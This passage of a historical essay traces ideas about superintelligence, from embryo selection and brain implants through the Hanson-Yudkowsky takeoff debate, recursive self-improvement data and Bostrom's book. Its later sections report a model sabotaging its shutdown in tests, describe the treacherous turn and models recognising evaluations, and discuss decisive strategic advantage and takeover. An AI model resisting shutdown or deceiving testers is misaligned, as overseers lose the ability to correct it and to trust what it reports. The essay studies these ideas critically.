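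Couples should expect smaller gains than the table shows. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly reflected the advantages of growing up in a well-off family, which can't help anyone choose between two embryos from the same family. Turley (2021) adds that embryos differ even less when their parents are genetically similar, and that the children of IVF customers will grow up in different conditions from the people in the original studies.

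Some embryos also fail to implant. *PEStimate*, an online calculator for disease risks, is the first such model to allow for this, and its results show that earlier estimates of risk reduction were too high. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 50 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and transfers them in order from the highest score until one succeeds. The expected IQ gain falls by about 43 per cent, from 5.0 points to 2.8 with the new predictor.

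An average gain is also a poor guide to how a particular child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues studied large families with an average of ten grown children each, and scored the children for height, which is easier to predict than intelligence. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. That is better than chance, which would give about one in ten, but a couple who paid for selection might be disappointed.

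### Enhancement as a way to keep up with machines

Some people wanted enhancement mainly for what it might do about AI. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was an easier route to superhuman minds than building them. Yudkowsky now argues that the world should stop developing superintelligence and use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. The embryo paper came partly from the same circles. Carl Shulman co-wrote it while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to the institute's announcement, *New Paper* (2013).

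One round of selection won't produce a superintelligence. Taking the best of 1,000 embryos instead of the best of ten only about doubles the gain (1.7 times by the approximate formula that Karavani and colleagues used, 2.1 times by the exact one). Repeated selection is far more powerful. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would select embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits the idea to Shulman in 2009. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, choosing the best of 50 embryos once gains about 17 points. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten could gain up to 58, if selection didn't use up the genetic variation.

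That estimate depends on the scores remaining accurate for people unlike any who have ever lived. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that predictions rose in a straight line across the range of scores, and that people three standard deviations above the average did around one to two standard deviations better in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. But each round of choosing the best of ten raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so three rounds from average parents would go beyond that range. The technique also doesn't exist for people, because although researchers had bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells by 2025, nobody had made a usable human egg that way.

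Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to keep pace with AI. A child from an embryo selected in late 2026 will turn 20 in 2047, two years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The effect on the population would also be small at first. IVF accounted for about 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023, so a gain of 5 points for each of those children would have raised the average for all babies born that year by 0.13 points.

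Adults would need something quicker, but drugs help only a little. A 2020 meta-analysis led by Carl Roberts found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved healthy adults' performance on cognitive tests by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and modafinil by about an eighth.

Brain-computer interfaces have attracted much bigger hopes. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, said in 2019 that its long-term aim was a kind of symbiosis with AI. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor with his thoughts at about 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse. By September 2025, Neuralink reported that 12 people had implants, all of them severely paralysed.

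Implants that decode speech have gone further. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. He managed about 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. This is a wonderful result for someone who has lost his voice, but a healthy person would gain nothing from it.

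Brain implants with better electrodes may not let people convey information much faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2025 that people produce only about 10 bits of information a second in tasks as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in far more. If the bottleneck is in the brain, an implant that reads a person's intentions can't be much faster than fingers.

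There is a little evidence that an implant could improve thinking itself. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. When they played back patterns based on the patients' own successful memories, performance on a short-term memory task improved by about 35 per cent. Those patients had impaired memories, and nobody has shown that the method would work on healthy memories.

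## The Singularity Institute and the dispute over fast self-improvement

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In a later message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled thinking "Yes, he's right", and then knowing how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months afterwards he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced it in a message called *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), where he gave the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

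### From speed to safety

Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999) still wanted to move quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed building a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This program would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. The dates were targets rather than forecasts. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he estimated that 2010 was the deadline for getting a superintelligence into place first.

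Volunteers would write the core software, and companies would develop it further because it made programming cheaper. Yudkowsky was perceptive in calling source code the natural domain of AI, since AI companies in 2026 use AI in their own research largely to write code. Although he now wants a treaty to stop such projects, he then wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI and, if that failed, to evade it, moving the project to Australia or China if necessary.

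In posts from 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he hadn't worried more about the AI itself. As a teenager he had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. But a machine could have an accurate account of the things people value without having the goal of providing those things.

Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, and the plan changed to a small private team. The next year, Yudkowsky (2001) described in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* how to create Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI designed so that its goals remain good for people. He argued that an AI's psychology would differ from ours in ways that depend on its designers' decisions. If so, a machine needn't inherit the human appetite for power, but it also won't inherit human kindness.

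He dated the decisive change to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a September 2008 post, he described looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done. The date depends on his memory, but the texts of 1996, 1999 and 2001 confirm the direction of the change. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

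### Summits, donors and a new name

The institute became better known for its conferences than for any software. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006. Kurzweil was a main speaker, and critics also spoke, including Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Summits followed every year until 2012, mostly in the San Francisco area and New York. They brought researchers together with wealthy people, and DeepMind's founders used the 2010 summit to reach an investor.

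That investor, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, also helped pay for the summits and gave the institute well over $1 million. In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky had expected Silicon Valley millionaires to become the main source of funds.

The summits' success made the institute's name a problem, because most people now associated "singularity" with Kurzweil's curves. In December 2012 the institute sold the summit and its own name to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

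Donors had also begun to ask for better arguments. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the institute's competence and reasoning in 2012. Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it neglected "tool" AI, software that works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, as a route planner does. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed, saying that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky co-founded, gave the institute, by then called MIRI, $500,000 in 2016.

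Goertzel, who had worked with the institute, said that anyone who wanted a clear argument for its "Scary Idea" basically had to construct it themselves. The LessWrong post *Ben Goertzel* quotes his version, in which an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard (very fast) takeoff and then probably have goals that are bad for people. He thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them. If each "probably" means 70 per cent, the chance of disaster is 49 per cent, which is still frightening. A critic therefore has to show that one of the steps is unlikely, not just unproven.

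### One project or a whole economy

Hanson disputed the idea of a fast takeoff. He and Yudkowsky had argued about it since 1996, and in late 2008 they debated it at length in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, local jump in capability. Yudkowsky expected the jump to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*).

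Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and keep the results secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. The team had an enormous head start, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

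Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools helped people work but didn't redesign the brains doing the inventing.

Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that hold the leader back, such as information leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They still disagreed about how things would turn out.

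| Question of fact | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Where does most progress come from? | insights that compound inside one project | many small innovations across an economy |
| Can rivals keep up? | probably not, if the leader improves itself fast enough | mostly, because information leaks and firms trade |
| Which past events are the best guide? | the origin of life and of human brains | also farming and industry, whose gains spread more widely |

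In his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or could use computers from 2018. He guessed that not much would change. Moore's law might take 19 months per doubling with the older computers, or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18. Ten years of progress at 18 months per doubling is about a hundredfold, so on his guess computers a hundred times as powerful would speed up chip research by only about 6 per cent.

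This seems to support Hanson, since it means the existing feedback is very weak. But Yudkowsky thought it was weak because people were still doing the thinking, which they wouldn't be in Solomonoff's speed explosion. The example therefore explains why computers hadn't caused an explosion by 2008, but it doesn't show whether they would once they did the research.

### A small difference in the exponent

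A modest disagreement about returns could matter a great deal, as the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p shows. With k = 0.1 again and x starting at 1, the solution is x = (1 + 0.01t)^10 if p is 0.9 and x = (1 − 0.01t)^−10 if p is 1.1.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

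Each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before if p = 0.9, and about 7 per cent less time if p = 1.1. The first doubling takes 7.2 years at p = 0.9 and 6.7 years at p = 1.1, a difference few observers could detect. After ten doublings, the next takes 14.4 years at p = 0.9 and 3.3 years at p = 1.1.

With p = 1.1 and this value of k, a project would need decades to pull away, so its rivals would have plenty of time to copy it. Yudkowsky's forecast of a foom within weeks needs much stronger feedback, a much faster pace, or both. Hanson could accept very fast growth and still deny that one project would leave the rest behind. He had predicted that an economy with machine minds might take between a month and a year to double.

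### Fermi's pile and the economics of reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the dispute into a form that evidence could settle. He asked what returns an AI would get by reinvesting its mental work in larger, faster or better-designed minds. Separating this question from that of a general economic speed-up was an advance, because most earlier equations described growth in technology or output rather than minds that build more intelligent minds.

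The report begins with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. (It isn't the constant k in the growth equation.) In Fermi's reactor *k* reached 1.0006, and activity doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, activity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

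Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy, but the example shows why the difference in delay between rewriting software and building chip factories matters so much. He then described three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle, with *k* below 1.** Each equal step in performance needs many times more work, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the work invested. If an AI invests 1,000 units, it gets back 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
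- **Combustion, with *k* slightly above 1.** AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which contributes far more to AI research than any single AI does. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
- **Explosion, with *k* well above 1 for prompt improvements.** One AI rewrites its software or obtains more hardware, and becomes capable enough to design new technology before the quick gains run out.

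His main evidence for the explosion came from human evolution. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence apparently didn't need exponentially more effort. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution may also be a poor guide to engineering, because a change that evolves easily could be hard to program, and vice versa.

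The report asked people on each side to write down their curves and say which historical observations would prove them wrong, which neither man had done in 2008. It didn't supply the curves itself.

### What the laboratories report

By 2026 researchers had something closer to direct evidence, but people were using "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two researchers pointed out that some people mean any feedback from AI to AI development. Others mean feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or AI development without people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test than the first sense. A system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and such gains must continue from one successor to the next.

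In the loosest sense, self-improvement has begun. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. Code output per person was eight times as high by 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write whole files. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, posted an OpenAI chart in which daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

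These are the companies' own reports about products they sell, and none of the figures measures research progress. An increase in code may only mean that the code is longer, and the $600 figure measures cost. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weaker evidence about today's productivity than about the unreliability of self-reports.

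The figures support Yudkowsky's claim that software can take over much of the work of producing its successor, but not his prediction of a single winner, since rival companies report similar changes within months of one another.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stayed fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The total strength of this feedback plays the role of p in the growth equation. The process accelerates if p is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

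They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to estimate the links. Doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which suggests that effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace. For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

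The actual figure seems to have been lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up over roughly that period, or 9 per cent a point. A rate of 15 per cent a point would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues thought fourfold was very likely an overestimate, and on their central estimates the evidence so far favours Hanson.

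The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold annual gain, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold by Anson Ho of Epoch. At the tenfold rate, if research effort still triples, the same effort would produce more progress, and the loop would require a smaller contribution from AI.

| Speed-up from AI over the 16 points | Extra research productivity per doubling of efficiency | Enough if algorithms improve threefold a year? (100% needed) | Enough if they improve tenfold? (39% needed) |
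|---|---|---|---|
| twofold | 22% | no | no |
| fourfold | 48% | no | yes |

A twofold speed-up is at the top of the range technical workers gave in a 2026 METR survey. Only the most favourable combination in the table passes the threshold, but it uses two published estimates, so an acceleration isn't far-fetched. The effect of each new point is probably also rising, which an average over the period hides. Two co-authors wrote in a note for METR that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

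### An explosion without a winner

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how strong feedback could occur without a single winner, although Yudkowsky and Hanson tended to argue as if the two went together. Each laboratory has its own value of *k*, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If two laboratories each have a value of 0.7, neither can sustain an acceleration alone. But if each also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the combined value is 1.1, and the pair accelerates. Progress would then accelerate, as Yudkowsky expected, while laboratories shared innovations, as Hanson expected.

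In the model, the time each cycle takes also limits how quickly an acceleration can build. If *k* is 1.5 and each new system takes six months to develop and put to work, a small extra gain can double no faster than about every ten months, however much research the laboratory does. For the gain to double in under two weeks, the cycle would have to shrink to about a week. Burtsev adds that fast progress alone doesn't show that feedback is strong, because it can come from more money and computing.

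### Many small insights, and a few large ones

The NanoGPT speedrun is a rare case in which insights can be counted. In this public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4 per cent each. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 made only small contributions when used to improve an already highly optimised version.

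The contest closely resembles Hanson's account, with many people building on one another's modest discoveries. But its rules fix the target, and larger inventions may matter more at the frontier. In a 2025 study of algorithmic progress, Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 that they could explain to the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few deep insights are important, but it counts against his view on secrecy, because Google researchers published the transformer and their rivals used it.

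Gundlach's team also found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing without more chips, so under this model a program couldn't improve itself very far in a few days.

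Yudkowsky has since said that general abilities needed much simpler designs than he had expected, and that much of the progress came from more computing. He now thinks a rapid gain in capability could come before any recursive self-improvement. He also thinks reality has turned out even further from Hanson's position than he had predicted. That is partly fair, since Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and general learning methods have done far better. But AI developers' need for huge amounts of computing also makes them depend on chip makers, power companies and investors, as Hanson's account would suggest.

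### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. Epoch estimated that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for final training runs. If AI suddenly supplied a million new researchers, they would have to share the existing computers.

How much that matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, for instance by choosing them better. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their simpler model, researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly easily, which favours a fast, software-driven takeoff. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they found instead that a shortage of computing power would hold researchers back. The data didn't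 settle which of their models was right.

AI may also improve only part of the process. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't yet improve hold it back. Such a spurt could look like the start of Yudkowsky's explosion but then turn into Hanson's steadier growth.

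### Adoption outside the laboratory

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people misjudge the speed of AI because they look mainly at inventions. Someone must also build useful products from them, and organisations must then change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the term includes technologies that transform society.

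Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In one of their examples, hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Developers often can't discover such failures without testing on real patients, and hospitals rightly limit how fast anyone can run such tests.

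This favours Hanson on how quickly the economy will change, and it fits the early data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The same obstacle matters less for feedback inside a laboratory, which can adopt its own tools without waiting for hospitals or regulators, as OpenAI's rapid rise in spending suggests. Coding and algorithm design could therefore accelerate for some time while most businesses changed slowly. But the laboratories would still need other people's consent to expand their computing. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

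## Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence

In 1997, Bostrom proposed a philosophy that would aim at prediction, and the same year he attempted a prediction himself. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His definition of superintelligence covered social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. It excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

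Bostrom first estimated how much computing a brain does. His lower figure was Moravec's estimate from the retina, 10^14 operations a second. For the upper figure he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, about 6 doublings short of the lower figure and 16 short of the upper one. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005, and another IBM machine, Summit, passed the upper one in 2018.

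Bostrom's estimate for the software was a "wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's learning methods for programmers to copy them. He argued that there might be only a few such methods, because the cortex seems to be a general-purpose learner. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area learned to respond to visual features. His idea that a simple learning method and a lot of experience would be enough has held up well. But he wrote that backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a neural network according to its share of the error, suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons and didn't scale well. Developers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections.

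In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. The original paper dealt with the danger in a single paragraph. He expected people to build superintelligence even if nobody could guarantee it would be harmless.

### Three years' money

In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford University more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom hired a handful of researchers on temporary contracts, and they did not have to teach (Ough, 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). The money was meant to last three years.

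At first the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, with support from a European Union grant. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that researchers sometimes took on less relevant work just to pay the bills. They also helped start Overcoming Bias, the blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate. In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about existential risks. The chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest, and in January 2011 he gave an early draft to participants at a conference in Oxford.

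Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Few of its main ideas were new to readers of the Extropians' mailing list or Yudkowsky's posts. Bostrom's contribution was to define the argument's terms, separate its steps and put it in a form that academics could cite and criticize. He warned in the preface that many of the points in the book were probably wrong.

### Five paths and three forms

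The book describes five paths to superintelligence: AI, copying a brain into a computer, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom expected a machine to reach superintelligence first. He thought biological enhancement could produce somewhat superhuman people, who might then speed up the work on machine superintelligence. He had little hope for brain implants.

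Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do roughly a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans, as humans think better than chimpanzees, and so corresponds to Vinge's strong superhumanity. Bostrom argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter less in the long run than they seem to.

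### Effort divided by difficulty

How long would it take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence? In Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought that a takeoff, if it happened at all, would probably be explosive. His reasoning uses one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

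Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the developers, the rest of the world and the system itself. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system starts contributing more than everyone else combined.

To see how the equation works, let people's effort stay fixed at 1 and let the system contribute I, which starts at zero. Total effort is then 1 + I. Suppose recalcitrance also stays at 1, so that people working alone would raise I by 1 each year. The equation becomes:

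dI/dt = (1 + I)/1

I = e^t − 1

The system reaches the crossover, I = 1, in just over eight months. It reaches I = 100 after 4.6 years, whereas people alone would have needed a century.

Now suppose that recalcitrance rises in step with the system's ability, so that it equals 1 + I:

dI/dt = (1 + I)/(1 + I) = 1

I = t

The extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra help, so even at the end, when the system is doing 99 per cent of the work on itself, it improves no faster than its human designers could have improved it at the original difficulty.

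| How recalcitrance changes | Years to I = 1 | Years to I = 10 | Years to I = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 1 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| rises as the square root of 1 + I | 0.8 | 4.6 | 18 |
| rises in proportion to 1 + I | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| rises as the square of 1 + I | 1.5 | 60 | 5,100 |

If recalcitrance falls as 1/(1 + I) instead, I becomes infinite after exactly one year. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low at the critical stage because plenty of computers might already be available, and a machine that learned to read properly could then learn from all the text on the internet. Language models did learn from much of that text, but over several years rather than in one burst.

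The equation defines recalcitrance as effort divided by progress, so it fits any history and can be used for forecasting only if someone specifies in advance how recalcitrance will change. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of AI's feedback into AI research are one attempt to find out how it changes. In their central estimates, recalcitrance was rising too quickly for that feedback to keep progress accelerating.

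### Can one number measure a mind?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in 2015 and objected to writing differential equations for intelligence, as if it were a single quantity with no upper limit. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thought the conclusions depended on it, especially the quick passage from human to superhuman ability. If intelligence is a collection of different abilities, some may improve quickly while others barely improve, and there may be no moment at which a machine becomes "twice as intelligent".

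The book contains a partial reply. Bostrom stops treating intelligence as a single quantity when he discusses what a machine could do to the world, and instead lists six "superpowers": strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, earning money and improving its own intelligence. A machine that had only the last of these could use it to acquire the others. The argument can therefore start from one ability, as Chalmers had also pointed out, provided that this ability leads to the rest.

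Models from 2025 and 2026 that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. This gives Bostrom some support, because it means that a single score has some meaning. But the evidence so far favours Davis on the speed of the takeoff. Systems that could solve very hard mathematical problems still relied on people to choose research questions and to rescue long projects that had gone wrong. While that remains true, progress can be only as fast as the weakest necessary ability allows.

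### What a lead is worth

A project has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead to achieve complete world domination. It could then create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Whether any project gets that far depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. Bostrom found that the leader in past technological races was usually a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

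How far a leading project pulls ahead depends on how fast intelligence grows. Suppose two projects improve exponentially and one is six months ahead. If intelligence doubles every year, the leader stays only about 1.4 times as intelligent as its rival. For the same lead to give a thousandfold advantage, intelligence would have to double about every 18 days.

The atomic bomb also suggests an objection, since the United States had a four-year monopoly on it and didn't take over the world. Bostrom answered that a machine wouldn't have the scruples, fear of failure or internal politics that hold human governments back. That is plausible if the machine's goal is to get as much as possible of something, but this assumption needs a defence, which he gives only later in the book.

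Hanson had long doubted that one project could leave the rest of the economy behind. Drexler, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in its 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could instead reach superhuman levels as a large collection of specialised services, which could automate AI research itself without any single agent having plans for the world. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, similarly told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems instead of one that breaks out and takes over.

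So far, the close race among today's AI companies is evidence against a single winner. The other half of the criticism has held up less well. Companies now sell AI agents that pursue a goal for hours and choose their own steps, because customers want whole jobs done. Baum had allowed for this, saying that the technology might change direction and make the institute's ideas "seem correct again". Bostrom never claimed that having many winners would be safe. In a chapter on such outcomes, he described competing owners copying digital workers so cheaply that wages fell below what a human being needs to live.

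### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

Bostrom had already published the next two steps in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. One, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine the ends. A chess program, for example, can search as thoroughly for the moves most likely to lose as for those most likely to win.

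In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that Bostrom's case relies on two different senses of "intelligence". They said a machine would need general intelligence to take over the world, the kind that lets people reflect on anything, including their own aims. But they found the orthogonality thesis plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to given ends. A machine with general intelligence, they argued, could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that it could, but would judge the answer by the values it already had.

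Häggström's reply seems to be a sound defence of the thesis as a claim about which goals are possible. But the thesis doesn't establish which goals are likely, and that depends on how developers train their machines.

The second step is the claim that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones. Whatever its final goal, a machine will usually do better if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine built to make paperclips turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It endangers people even without being hostile to them, because they could switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

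In 2025 the research group Palisade reported behaviour that resembled the first of these intermediate goals. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the end. Even when instructed to allow the shutdown, the model sabotaged it in 7 runs out of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, and found in similar tests that the behaviour disappeared once they made clear that the shutdown took priority. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under stricter instructions. These results support Bostrom a little, but a model that has learned to get past almost any obstacle to finishing a task would behave the same way without any general goal of surviving.

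### Why not just give it good goals?

Bostrom thought it would be extremely hard to write human values into a machine. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes into their brains. Each correction tends to leave another loophole, and no programming language has a command for "happiness". He therefore preferred methods by which a machine would learn people's values, or work out what they would want if they knew more.

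Testing might not help either, because of what Bostrom called the treacherous turn: a weak machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to pursue them openly. Suppose you think a machine is equally likely to be good or deceptive. If a good machine passes your test 99 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 95 per cent, a pass should raise your confidence that the machine is good only from 50 to 51 per cent. In 2025, companies found that their models sometimes recognised when they were being tested, which makes this worry harder to dismiss.

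Davis thought that Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of describing good goals. He argued that a superintelligence would have read everything, so its designers could name some admirable people, all of them dead so that the machine couldn't manipulate them, and tell it to do nothing that they would have seriously disapproved of. Some readers in 2015 thought the proposal sounded like a joke, but it looks much better now that language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and respond to a request to cheer someone up with ordinary suggestions rather than electrodes in the brain.

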